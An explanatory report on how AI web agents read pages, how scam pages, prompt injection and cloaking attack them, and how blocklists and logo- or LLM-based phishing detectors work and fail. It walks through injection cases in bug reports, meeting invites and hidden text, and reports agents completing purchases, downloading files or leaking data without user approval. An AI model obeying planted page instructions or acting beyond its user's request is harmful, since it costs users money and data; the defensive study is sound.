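# Safe browsing and visual web scraping tools for AI agents: what they protect against and what they cannot

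## How an AI agent reads a web page, and how a page can harm it

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by opening web pages, reading them, clicking and typing. People use such agents to look things up, shop, book travel and manage their accounts. Some agents are built into their own browser, such as those in Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Others, such as the open-source project Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. Both kinds read pages written by strangers and act on what they read, so a fraudulent or malicious page can cause the user to lose money, passwords or private data.

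Developers can give an agent two kinds of tool. A safe browsing check looks for signs of fraud in an address or a page before the agent uses it. A visual scraper extracts data from an image of the page instead of from its code. It appeals mainly because a page's code changes more often than its appearance, though some developers also promote it as a protection.

### One browsing step

One task in WebVoyager, a test set for web agents, is to find the price of a two-year warranty for a product on Amazon. The agent turns the request into a goal and picks an address to open. The browser requests that address, receives code from the server and renders the page, which means that it runs the code and draws the result. Companies other than the one named in the address (third parties) supply much of the content, such as advertisements, payment forms and booking widgets. *What It Is, Not What It Says*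 (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, and a median of 66 per site among the top thousand sites.

Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, converts the page into text, a picture or both, and passes the result to the model with the user's request and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with an action. If it has read text, it identifies an element, such as a search box, by the number the harness gave it, and states what to type there. If it has only a picture, it gives screen coordinates. The harness performs the action, the page changes, and the cycle starts again. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes this as a sense-plan-act loop that runs until the task is complete.

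The harness matters for security because it controls what the model sees and usually carries out the model's choice without an independent check. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 popular open-source projects and found that 83.8% use fixed rules to turn the model's choice into a browser operation. These rules determine which button to press, but the harnesses that the paper went on to test did too little to check whether pressing it was necessary, safe or in line with the user's goal.

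### What the model receives

The fullest input is the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, displayed or not. Agents usually receive it as HTML, the code used to write web pages. It contains the address behind each link, the fields of each form and any hidden text. It conveys appearance poorly, so a model may struggle to tell which button stands out or which box covers another. It is also very long. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a single text box, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of HTML.

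Browsers also keep a simplified version of the DOM, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. Each entry gives an element's role (such as heading, link or text box), label and current state. The tree omits decorative code, so Vardanyan's text box shrinks to two entries. But it also omits useful information. In a wiki home page from *TimeWarp* (2026), the tree version of a link has a number, the word "link", a name and a note that the user can click it, while the HTML version also includes the destination. An agent with only that tree cannot tell where a link leads until it follows it. As Iqbal points out, the tree also leaves out hidden form fields, which the browser submits along with the visible ones. If a site's developers never labelled a button, the model may be unable to recognise it from the tree.

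Developers still have a financial reason to use the accessibility tree. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) excluded full HTML from its experiments because it uses far more tokens than the alternatives. But HTML can be worth the higher price. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 completed more tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open-source models often did worse with HTML.

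A screenshot is a picture of the rendered page, and only a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can read it. It shows what a person would see, including logos, layout and any pop-up covering the page. It also includes content missing from the other two inputs, the DOM and the accessibility tree. For example, Google Sheets and the design program Figma draw much of their content onto a canvas, a blank area whose individual parts appear in neither. A screenshot leaves out link destinations, hidden text and anything below the edge of the window. Small targets are also hard to select. When Vardanyan tested Atlas in October 2025 on a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide, the agent sometimes needed several minutes of repeated attempts to choose a date.

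Many agents therefore take more than one kind of input. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 67.7% of projects could read pages as structured text, 39.8% could use screenshots or rendered layouts, and some could do both. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of reconstructed scam sites for testing agents, gave each agent a screenshot, a flat list of accessibility entries and, separately, the page's address.

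Adding a screenshot does not by itself make an agent safer. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks succeeded in 8.7% of runs when the agent received the tree alone and 10.5% when it also received a screenshot. That comparison covered one model on one calendar site, with about 105 runs for each condition, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

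Iqbal's explanation is that these inputs were not made for AI agents. The DOM exists for scripts, the accessibility tree for assistive technology and the screenshot for people. Inside a browser, each piece of content has an origin that limits what it may do, so an advertisement cannot click the site's checkout button. Once the harness has turned the page into one text or one picture, the model receives the advertisement and the button together, with no reliable indication of who wrote each.

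### Four ways a page can do harm

A page can deceive the agent about who runs it. A phishing page imitates a trusted service to collect passwords, payments or other private data. In *Scamlexity*, a test by the security company Guardio, researchers opened a fake Walmart shop in the AI browser Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. Google Safe Browsing, the warning service active in Comet, did not block the page. According to The Hacker News' *Experts Find AI Browsers Can Be Tricked* (2025), Comet occasionally stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout by hand, but in several runs it went ahead alone. Guardio chose the scenario and ran the test itself, so the result shows that the failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it would.

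A page can also contain prompt injection, which is text or imagery that makes an agent follow an attacker instead of its user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers and notes that it can appear in a malicious site, in a third party's frame within a page or in an ordinary user review. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give an example from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. A user asks the agent to post a polite comment on a bug report, but a stranger has added an instruction to the report to click a link instead. Checking the page's address would not reveal the attack, because GitHub is a genuine site.

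Some pages deliver a harmful file or script. One of the ScamWorld sites offers a test version of the chat program Discord. When the agent presses the download button, a dialog appears with a request that the user turn off virus protection before installing. A script can also do damage without a download. For example, a crypto drainer is a page that gains access to a visitor's cryptocurrency wallet and empties it.

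Lastly, the agent can send private data out. The simplest route is the web address (URL), because a server normally records every URL visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a page that gets an agent to request a URL containing the user's email address. The attacker then reads the email address in the server's log. Loading an image in the background is enough to send the request, so the user may see nothing happen.

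Data can also leak between two legitimate sites. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one website from reading another's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number in an address. The policy applies only to scripts, so it does not stop an agent from reading a payment page, keeping the details in its history and entering them into a form on another site. Wang and colleagues describe a case with no attacker. One site displays another inside a frame, and the user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box. The agent then copies the framed site's content into a form belonging to the outer site.

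These harms can combine. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports another Guardio test, in which hidden text on a fake "prove you are human" page led Comet to download a file. A page can also cause harm without a lure. Wu and colleagues included pages with no injected instruction or deceptive wording, only an element that the agent had no reason to use. On a page for choosing courses, for example, an agent may fill in a credit-card field simply because it is there. These pages led the agent SeeAct to take unsafe actions in 50.00% of cases, compared with 49.37% for pages with explicit injections. The researchers inferred from the logs that crude attack wording sometimes alerts the model, whereas an empty field gives it no reason to be suspicious. This is a problem for any tool that looks for suspicious text.

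### Why the damage depends on what the agent holds

An agent that reads public pages in a browser with no logged-in accounts risks little more than a wrong answer or a bad download. Once a user logs in, the website recognises them by a session token, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request, so it treats whatever the agent does in that session as the user's own act. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the agent is a more valuable target because it works in the user's browser with the same context and data as the user. The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits extracted private information from Gmail through Comet when a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled.

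If an agent has access to the user's passwords, an attack can reach many accounts instead of one. The same article covers two attacks by Zenity Labs, another security firm, that began with instructions in a meeting invitation. One sent files from the user's computer to an outside server. The other took over the user's account with the password manager 1Password, but only if the user had installed the 1Password extension and left it unlocked. Perplexity has since fixed both vulnerabilities.

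When an agent has access to saved payment details, a mistake can immediately lose the user money. Iqbal notes that in some runs of the fake Walmart test, Comet filled in the saved address and card and completed the purchase within seconds. Without a saved card, the agent would have had to go back to the user. Agents may also be least careful with money. Wu and colleagues found that agents in ScamWorld went ahead with payments far more readily than they gave up credentials or wallet access.

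Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, argues that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with full access to banking, email and company systems. Even a rate that low adds up. If each hostile page has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that meets a hundred of them has about a 63% chance of failing at least once. The risk for an ordinary user depends on how many hostile pages their agent meets, and would be much lower for someone who sends it to the same three sites every day.

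### Two tools as examples

In 2026 Paras Tejpal, a self-taught solo developer in India, sought funding for two tools on Manifund, a website where donors pledge to fund projects. PhishVision checks an unknown address before an agent opens it. OpticParse takes a screenshot and uses a vision model to extract the fields a developer has asked for. They serve here as typical examples of their kinds, though neither is a leading product. The performance claims are Tejpal's own, including that PhishVision caught 34 of 50 fresh scam links in a test.

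Tejpal's reason, he wrote, was that his scripts kept failing on the web in two ways. Sometimes they opened a crypto drainer or a phishing page registered minutes earlier, too recently for Google Safe Browsing to have listed it. At other times they crashed on a legitimate site because someone there had renamed a piece of the page's code that the script relied on. PhishVision addresses the first problem and OpticParse the second, which is a reliability problem unrelated to attackers. A separate proposal uses screenshots for security, to find text hidden in a page's code.

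Tejpal asked for $3,500 to cover six months. About $1,200 would pay for rotating internet addresses, since scam sites soon block a scanner that always uses the same one. Another $1,300 was for servers to run the browsers, and $1,000 was for storage and bandwidth to publish the scam data he collects. Copies of the two proposals saved on 24 July and 5 September 2026 showed no bids. In both proposals, Tejpal named speed as the main difficulty, because a thorough scan might take 25 seconds and he expected developers to switch off any check that slowed their agents that much.

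A developer who wants to protect an agent has to do more than install a safe browsing tool and a visual scraping tool. The first step is to check the address, which a tool can do before the browser loads anything. The developer then has to assess the page from its appearance and code, extract the content that the task needs, and screen that content for instructions aimed at the agent. Because some attacks will pass all of these checks, the developer must also limit what a misled agent can do, and finally test all of these defenses against people who are trying to defeat them.

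## Checking an address before the agent opens it

If a check on the address finds a problem, the agent never sees the page. The usual tool is a blocklist, a list of known harmful addresses. The best-known is Google Safe Browsing, which supplies the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox. *PhishLang* (2024), a paper on phishing detection, reports that Safe Browsing and SmartScreen, Microsoft's equivalent in Edge, together protect nearly 95% of internet users.

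### How a lookup works

Sending every address to Google would give the company a record of everything the agent reads. Safe Browsing avoids this with a hash function, which converts any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but there is no practical way to run the calculation backwards. Google's *URLs and Hashing* sets out the steps. Suppose that an agent wants to open this invented address:

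`http://Pay.Example.com/offers/../login/index.html?id=7#top`

The same page can have many spellings of its address, so the software first normalises it. It puts the host name in lower case, removes "#top" (which only marks a position on the page) and resolves the two dots, which cancel the folder before them. The list may contain a single page, a folder or a whole site, so the software then drops the "http" and generates shorter versions. This address yields eight:

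```
pay.example.com/login/index.html?id=7
pay.example.com/login/index.html
pay.example.com/
pay.example.com/login/
example.com/login/index.html?id=7
example.com/login/index.html
example.com/
example.com/login/
```

A longer address can yield up to 30 versions. The software runs each version through the hash function SHA-256 and keeps the first four bytes of the 32-byte result. For the text "abc", those bytes are ba 78 16 bf, according to the documentation of *webrisk_hash 0.1.0*, a programming library for these lookups. The software sends only the four-byte prefixes to Google. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion values, far fewer than the number of possible addresses, so unrelated addresses can share a prefix and Google cannot be certain which one the agent wants.

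The server replies with the full hash of every listed address that begins with one of those prefixes, and the software compares them with the full hashes it calculated. If the blocklist contains the folder `pay.example.com/login/`, the fourth version matches and the software reports the address as unsafe. If the server returns only the hash of another address that shares a prefix, nothing matches and the agent may proceed.

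### What changed with real-time checks

Chrome used to compare addresses with a copy of Google's list of unsafe sites on the user's device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) explained that this had become too slow because most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes. Chrome began to query the list on Google's server instead. The query passes through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's IP address.

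Version 5 of the protocol makes the same kind of check available to other software. Google's *Real Time Mode* describes a procedure with three possible results: SAFE, UNSAFE and UNSURE. The software first looks in the Global Cache, a downloaded list of sites that are probably harmless. A match there gives UNSURE, and the software checks its stored copy of the blocklist instead. If there is no match, it looks for a recent answer to the same query and, if it finds none, sends the query to the server. A network error also gives UNSURE. SAFE means only that the address matched nothing on the list, so a scam site that nobody has reported can be rated SAFE.

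In 2024 Google was introducing a way for Chrome to load a page while the address check was still running, to avoid a delay. This suits people better than agents, because a person needs several seconds to read a form and type a password, while an agent can fill in the form as soon as the model replies. The harness should therefore hold back the agent's first action until the check finishes.

Google's *Permitted Use* limits the free interface to non-commercial work and sets a quota, which developers can ask to increase. A company that charges for its agent must use Web Risk, Google's commercial service, which follows the same hashing steps. Google's *Terms of Service* allow an application to block an address as unsafe only if it has received updated information within the past 30 minutes, so a developer cannot download the list once and rely on it. The application must also warn users that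 the service makes mistakes.

Privacy depends on which method the developer calls. SearchUrls sends Google the address itself, which Google may share with third parties. This makes it a poor choice for an agent whose addresses may contain an email address or a link to a private document. The method that sends hash prefixes avoids this problem.

### How many harmful sites the list contains

ScamWorld (Wu et al.) states that Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average of 4.5 days. Both figures come from *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim et al., 2025). The researchers collected 286,237 phishing addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), which pools reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. The dataset record dates the collection to April to September 2024. A program revisited each site every 30 minutes until it went offline, and the researchers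 compared the addresses with about 10.2 million entries downloaded from Safe Browsing. Those entries included 52,696 of the phishing addresses, or 18.41%.

The delay averaged 4.5 days because a minority of entries came very late, but the median was 5.8 hours. Even that was too slow for most purposes, since the median phishing site went offline after 5.46 hours. Of the sites that Safe Browsing listed, 83.93% had already gone offline when it listed them.

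The paper's averages are inconsistent. Its separate average lifespans for listed and unlisted sites imply an overall mean of about 40 hours, but it states a mean of 54. More importantly, the researchers used version 4 of the protocol and the list that Google distributes for storage on devices. They did not measure what Chrome would have blocked with a real-time check, or with Enhanced protection, an optional mode in which Google also uses machine learning to assess sites that it has not yet confirmed as unsafe.

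*ReDence* (2026) tested Chrome itself with Enhanced protection switched on, and the initial result was no better. Chrome flagged 16.3% of the scam sites, compared with 15.2% for SmartScreen and 20.1% for the Norton Safe Web browser extension. But the sample was different, as only 934 of its 4,042 sites were designed to steal passwords or other credentials. Of those, 61.2% were caught by at least one of the tools, compared with 17.4% of the other scams. The low detection rate for other scams is a problem for web agents, given how readily they made payments in ScamWorld.

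Thurrott's *Google is Adding Real-Time Threat Protection to Chrome* reports that Google expected real-time checks to block over 25% more phishing attempts. Google's 2024 announcement did not say what share of phishing attempts Chrome would catch. A 25% increase would raise coverage in the sample used by Lee and colleagues from 18.4% to about 23%. The researchers disclosed their findings to Google, but their paper does not mention a reply.

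In an earlier test by the consumer group Which?, Chrome on Windows blocked 28% of 800 new phishing sites and Firefox blocked 85%. Google objected that Firefox also relies mainly on Safe Browsing, according to TechSpot's *Study claims up to 75 percent of phishing websites make it past Chrome's defenses*. The objection is reasonable because two browsers that share a list should not differ so widely. Something about the test itself probably affected the result, but that does not establish that Chrome's true rate was high.

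Much of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of finding harmful sites. After *PhishLang* reported the addresses that Safe Browsing had missed, Safe Browsing's coverage of pages that use scripts to evade detection rose from 35% to 73%. Someone has to find a site before anyone can report it, and the first visitors may already have lost money by then. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analysed visits to 404,628 phishing pages. According to *Phishing campaigns from first to last victim take 21h on average*, security organisations detected each attack an average of nine hours after the first victim arrived.

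Adding more blocklists helps less than a developer might hope. In the data from Lee and colleagues, the best of seven other lists, OpenPhish, contained under 6% of the phishing addresses. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that PhishTank and OpenPhish typically listed a domain about four days after APWG had detected it. *PhishLumos* (2025) used patterns shared by known scam campaigns to find 77,391 new addresses and looked them up in VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 90 security tools. Nearly 20% of the addresses had no warning from any tool. The paper counts these as missed threats, though some may have been harmless sites that its method wrongly flagged.

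### Other warning signs in an address

Since blocklists miss so many new sites, developers also look for signs that an unlisted address is suspicious. One sign is a recently registered domain (a name such as example.com), because scammers often register a domain, use it briefly and abandon it. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites a report from the security company DomainTools that most newly observed domains go inactive after four hours, so the check requires very recent registration data. It also cites a finding by the content delivery company Akamai that 20.1% of newly registered domains were malicious. If the rest were harmless, an agent that refused every new domain would block about four harmless sites, such as those for new businesses and events, for each malicious one.

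Certificate logs can reveal a site before it has visitors. A certificate lets the browser encrypt its connection and confirm that the server controls the domain. The organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs, where a bank can watch for names that resemble its own. But a certificate does not show that the owner is honest, and a scammer can get one for free within minutes. The logs also contain only host names, so they cannot reveal a harmful page on an existing site.

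Software can compare spelling to detect, for example, that "arnazon" looks like "amazon". Normalisation converts letters from other alphabets into a plain code that no longer resembles the original name. These checks work only if the scammer imitates a name. Wu and colleagues documented a fake shop for the supermarket chain Aldi on a .shop domain that did not resemble Aldi's own. In *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026), a detector flagged every address it scored from a recent OpenPhish list but only 74.7% of a harder set with no brand name in the address. Comparing names can also produce false alarms for resellers, fan sites and a company's own promotional domains.

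A chain of redirects, in which one address automatically sends the browser to another, can also be suspicious. The fake Aldi shop advertised in the top sponsored position on Google Search, and the page its advertisement opened switched to a different domain after about a second. Lee and colleagues found that Safe Browsing was about eight times less likely to detect phishing addresses that redirected. But advertising networks, sign-in systems and link shorteners also use redirects, so blocking redirects would break many ordinary tasks.

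The server's numeric address is even less useful. Lee and colleagues found that 99.8% of the numeric addresses associated with phishing belonged to content delivery networks, companies that serve many customers from shared machines. Blocking one of those machines would also block legitimate sites.

### Why a good reputation can mislead

A scammer can avoid most of these warning signs by breaking into a genuine site whose domain has years of harmless history, a normal name and a valid certificate. PhishVision's developer says nearly all the scam links his tool misses lead to hacked WordPress blogs with clean, eight-year-old domains, where an attacker has put a page that steals passwords in an obscure subfolder. A blocklist can include that subfolder once someone has reported it, but a reputation score for the whole domain cannot distinguish it from the rest of the blog.

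Storing results to save time can cause the same error. The detector in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* originally saved one result per domain, so it could reuse one page's verdict for a different page on the same site. Its developers fixed this by storing results under the full address.

Scammers can use a free hosting platform to gain a good reputation without hacking an established site. Anyone can publish on a service such as Google Sites, and the new page benefits from the platform's age and certificate. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found that Safe Browsing covered 18.4% of phishing pages on such platforms, with a median delay of six hours. For phishing sites that attackers hosted themselves, it covered 74.2%, with a median delay of 51 minutes. That 74.2% is far higher than the overall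 18.41% that Lee and colleagues found two years later (the similarity between 18.4% and 18.41% is a coincidence). Coverage evidently depends heavily on which sites researchers collect and when, so no single percentage describes Safe Browsing in general.

A harmful post on a reputable platform is even harder to catch from its address. In the GitHub attack described earlier, the bug report has the same address before and after the stranger adds the instruction. Adding that address to the list would block the bug report that the user asked the agent to read, and the stranger could post the same text elsewhere.

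### Allowing only known sites

With an allowlist, the agent may open only the sites on the list. Unlike a blocklist, this keeps the agent away from scam sites that nobody has discovered yet. An allowlist suits an agent with a narrow job, such as copying invoices from one company system to another.

An allowlist also rules out much of what people want from a web agent. The agent cannot compare prices at shops the user has never heard of, follow a link from a new supplier or research a question whose answer could be anywhere. A developer can add more sites, but each one exposes the agent to more pages that nobody has examined.

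An allowlist entry can also be too broad. An entry for google.com and all its subdomains would include Google Sites, where strangers can publish pages. It would also let the agent click advertisements in Google Search, whose links start at a Google address and then redirect. The advertisement for the fake Aldi shop worked this way, so the software would have to check both the link and its final destination against the allowlist.

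Even a narrow allowlist entry does not make the content trustworthy, because an allowed site can still carry reviews, comments and advertisements from strangers. The developer still needs to screen what the agent reads there. Google takes a similar approach with its Global Cache. When an address matches the cache, the software skips the real-time query but still checks the address against its stored blocklist.

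### When to check again

A check covers one address at one moment. If the page redirects, the browser moves to an address that the first check may not have covered. Google's rules allow developers to look up the new address in Safe Browsing. Pop-ups and new tabs also need a check, because a page can open them without any request from the model. The check therefore belongs in the harness, where it can run every time the browser loads a new page. A tool that the model may call before choosing a link will miss any page that opens by itself.

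Links that the agent saves for later also need a new check before it opens them. If an agent spends an hour working through 20 search results, Safe Browsing may list one of the sites during that time. A link's destination can also change. Lee and colleagues describe an Instagram phishing campaign that changed its redirect addresses nine times within 24 hours. Stored check results should therefore expire quickly. The detector in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* keeps them for five minutes.

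A page can change without producing a new address to check. Google designed Safe Browsing for addresses that would appear in the browser's address bar, and tells developers not to use it for the separate scripts and images that a page loads. Google also doesn't count it as a new address when a script rewrites the address bar without loading another page. A harmless page can therefore turn into a payment form after the check has finished. Lee and colleagues found that 10.5% of phishing sites had changed their content or code between discovery and takedown. Software has to examine the page itself to detect such changes.

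## Judging a page by its appearance and code

A scammer can copy a bank's logo, colours and login form, but cannot normally put the copy on the bank's own domain. Reference-based phishing detection therefore works out which company a page appears to belong to, then checks whether that company uses the domain. It doesn't need anyone to have reported the address, so it can catch a site that is only minutes old.

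### Matching a logo to a domain

The method took its modern form in *Phishpedia* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The detector opens an address in an isolated browser and takes a screenshot. A neural network draws boxes around anything that looks like a logo or an input field and gives each box a confidence score, and the software keeps the highest-scoring logo. Another network converts that logo into a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers that represents its appearance. The software then compares the vector with those of known logos by calculating their cosine similarity:

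```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Here a and b are the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Phishpedia treats anything above 0.83 as a match. Its reference list covers 181 brands. For each brand, it includes the legitimate domains and several versions of the logo, because companies redesign their logos. If a page shows PayPal's logo on a domain that is not on PayPal's list, Phishpedia reports the page as phishing and names PayPal as the target.

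In a test on 29,496 phishing pages from OpenPhish and 29,951 pages from popular websites, Phishpedia caught 87.1% of the phishing pages. Of its alarms, 98.2% were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the pages from popular websites. The analysis took 0.19 seconds, after about 1.88 seconds to load the page and capture the screenshot.

However, many harmless pages carry another company's logo. A news site may have a Facebook button, and a small shop may let customers sign in with Google. *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a check for whether the page asks for credentials. Its detector, PhishIntention, examines the arrangement of fields, buttons and labels. If it recognises a brand but finds no login form, it clicks up to three promising links and examines the pages they open.

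On 3,049 legitimate sites that displayed other companies' logos or advertisements, PhishIntention's false-alarm rate was 5.1%, compared with 45.5% for Phishpedia. In a two-month test on sites that had just received certificates, PhishIntention found 1,942 real phishing pages and raised 139 false alarms, while Phishpedia found 2,071 and raised 1,033. The extra check thus removed most of the false alarms but reduced the number of phishing pages found by about 6%.

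### What language models add

A reference list of brands needs upkeep, and most companies will never be on it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, replaced the list with the brand information a language model learned in training. Their detector, PhishLLM, turns the logo into a short description plus any letters in it, then prompts GPT-3.5 for that company's domain. Because the model may make up a domain, PhishLLM searches Google Images for the suggested domain's logo and accepts the domain only if the logos match. It also uses the model to check whether the page's visible text asks for sensitive information.

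PhishLLM caught 75.0% of 6,075 phishing pages, compared with 43.9% for Phishpedia and 33.9% for PhishIntention. It raised no false alarms on 6,075 harmless pages, but those pages came from the 15,000 most popular websites, nearly all of which Google would have indexed. That made the test easier, because PhishLLM checks whether Google has indexed a domain before raising an alarm and, if so, treats the site as legitimate unless it is on a web-hosting service. False alarms could be more common on sites too new to be indexed, such as that of a small shop that opened last week.

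A developer can also skip the separate steps and ask a model directly whether a page is phishing. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave six models the address, screenshot and HTML of 19,131 phishing pages collected between January and September 2024 and of 243 harmless pages. They ran the two older detectors on the same pages, both with the original reference lists and with 190 brands added to them. The table shows the results for four of the models and for the older detectors with the longer lists.

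| Detector | Phishing pages caught | Harmless pages flagged | Harmless pages rated "uncertain" | Mean time per phishing page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 22.2% | 5.3 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 2.7 s |
| Llama | 70.1% | 6.6% | 0% | 4.3 s |
| Qwen | 65.2% | 1.2% | 30.9% | 5.9 s |
| Phishpedia, longer list | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 1.3 s |
| PhishIntention, longer list | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.4 s |

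GPT-4.1's results depend on how the harness handles an "uncertain" answer. If the harness blocks those pages too, the catch rate rises to 99.1%, but the agent loses access to a quarter of the harmless pages. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise. GPT-4.1 flagged seven of 243 harmless pages, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.4% to 5.8%. Each harmless page came from a different brand that scammers might imitate, so the sample did not test how the models treat obscure but honest businesses. Both commercial models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

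Phishpedia's catch rate was half what it had been in its original test, probably because the new sample was more varied. In the original test, 43% of the pages imitated Microsoft or PayPal. For the new sample, Ji and Kim kept at most three pages from each group of similar screenshots, which removed most copies of widely used designs.

Ji and Kim also measured which inputs help a model identify the imitated brand. Gemini named the right brand for 94.4% of pages from the screenshot alone, 71.7% from the HTML alone and 29.5% from the address alone. With all three inputs, it was right for 93.7%, slightly worse than with the screenshot alone. They recommend relying on the screenshot and turning to the HTML when the screenshot doesn't contain enough information.

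### Pages that escape

A detector with a reference list misses pages imitating any brand not on the list, such as a local bank. A developer can add brands without retraining the network. When Lin and colleagues added 51 brands that Phishpedia had not trained on, it caught 87.5% of the pages imitating them. But in Ji and Kim's test, adding 190 brands raised Phishpedia's catch rate only from 35.2% to 43.2%. In about 96% of the remaining misses, the match fell below the similarity threshold.

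A logo can fall below the threshold because the scammer has altered it, or because the company uses a version that isn't on the list. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these pages but would also match more unrelated logos. PhishLLM, which uses a language model, sometimes failed on logos that were hard to describe in words, although PhishIntention could match the same images directly.

*KnowPhish* (2024) describes phishing pages that have no logo and name the company only in their text. It uses a language model to read the name from the HTML. Pages without logos could become more common as scammers use AI to build them. In *PHISHGEN* (2026), Ji, Kim and colleagues had 14 language models imitate four well-known sites. The brand's name was recognisable in 84.4% of the results, but its logo in only 18.2%. In 64 phishing kits, the ready-made packages that scammers use, the figures were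 90.6% and 42.2%.

Fake shops and investment platforms with invented names are harder still for these detectors, because they imitate no real company whose domain the software could compare with theirs. This is a serious gap for a web agent that can make payments, since most of the scam sites in the ReDence sample were not designed to steal credentials. Ji and Kim's high catch rates do not show whether language models would close this gap, because every phishing page in their sample imitated a brand. Crypto drainers, which ask visitors to connect a wallet, are a related problem. PhishLLM looks for requests for credentials, and its developers acknowledge that detecting wallet-connection pages needs further work.

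A visual detector should catch hacked sites more easily than a reputation check does. A fake PayPal login on a hacked eight-year-old blog still has the wrong domain, however good the blog's history. PhishLLM loses this advantage by clearing domains that Google has indexed, and its paper treats hacked sites as out of scope.

A language model also reads whatever the scammer writes, so the scammer can add text telling it to call the page harmless. PhishLLM puts markers around the page's text and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. One such attack reduced the detection of login pages by 1 percentage point with the markers and by 89 points without them. The attack used a single fixed sentence, so the result does not show how well the markers would work against an attacker who kept revising the wording to get past them.

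### When the scanner and the agent receive different pages

All these results assume that the detector checks the same page the agent will load. But many tools open an address in their own browser and return a verdict, and the agent then opens the address separately. The server can answer the two requests differently. A technique called cloaking exploits this by showing a harmless page to a security scanner and a different one to the intended victim.

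The simplest filter uses the visitor's network address. Security scanners often run in data centres, whose addresses are easy to recognise. A scam site can also block any address that visits too often, which is why Tejpal budgeted for rotating addresses. The PhishIntention study used several virtual private networks, which route traffic through other computers, to visit each site from different addresses.

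Changing the address does not disguise the browser. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains how a website can build a fingerprint of a visitor. The browser sends its version, operating system and language with each request, and a script can make it draw a hidden image whose exact pixels vary with the graphics hardware. Programs that control a browser automatically, as most agents do, can leave further traces. Agents are also more alike than people, because thousands of copies may run with the same settings.

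Behaviour identifies agents more reliably than browser fingerprints do. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded seven AI browsing agents and human users as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. Fingerprints were of limited use when several agents shared one, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection found one.

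A scammer could use the same signals to serve a harmful page only to AI agents. People and ordinary scanners would get a harmless version, so a user who opened the link to investigate would find nothing wrong. *A Whole New World* adds that a site might identify the language model behind an agent and choose an attack that works on that model. The FP-Agent experiment showed that websites can recognise agents, but did not measure how many scammers already do this.

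Sites can also use timing to hide from scanners. A site can stay harmless while scanners examine its new domain and change an hour later, or a script can wait before it displays a form. In its field trial, PhishIntention allowed two seconds for a new page to load, so it would have missed anything that appeared later. Other sites use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. In *PhishDecloaker*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues built a detector that can get past these puzzles, and it found 7.6% more phishing sites in a 30-day trial. That figure covers only CAPTCHAs, not other forms of cloaking.

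Scanning inside the agent's own session would remove the difference between the scanner's visit and the agent's. The harness already has the rendered page, so it can pass the same screenshot and DOM to the detector before it lets the agent act. The detector receives whatever the site served to that agent, including pages shown only to agents or behind a login. This also avoids a second page load, which took up most of Phishpedia's two seconds.

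The page's scripts will already have run by the time of the scan, so the developer still needs the earlier address check. The harness should also repeat the scan before the agent submits a form, because the page may have changed. PhishIntention's method of clicking links would be risky in a logged-in session, where a click could place an order. If the detector runs on another company's server, that company receives pictures of the user's email or bank account.

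Guardio, whose tests of Comet are described earlier, sells a detector that developers can build into AI browsers and agents. The company claims that the detector can spot cloaking, reaches a verdict in 10 to 30 milliseconds and blocks 400 times as many threats as "leading solutions". Its product page gives no sample, test method or false-alarm rate. Most web pages take longer than 30 milliseconds to load, so the figure presumably excludes loading time.

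### PhishVision's test of 50 links

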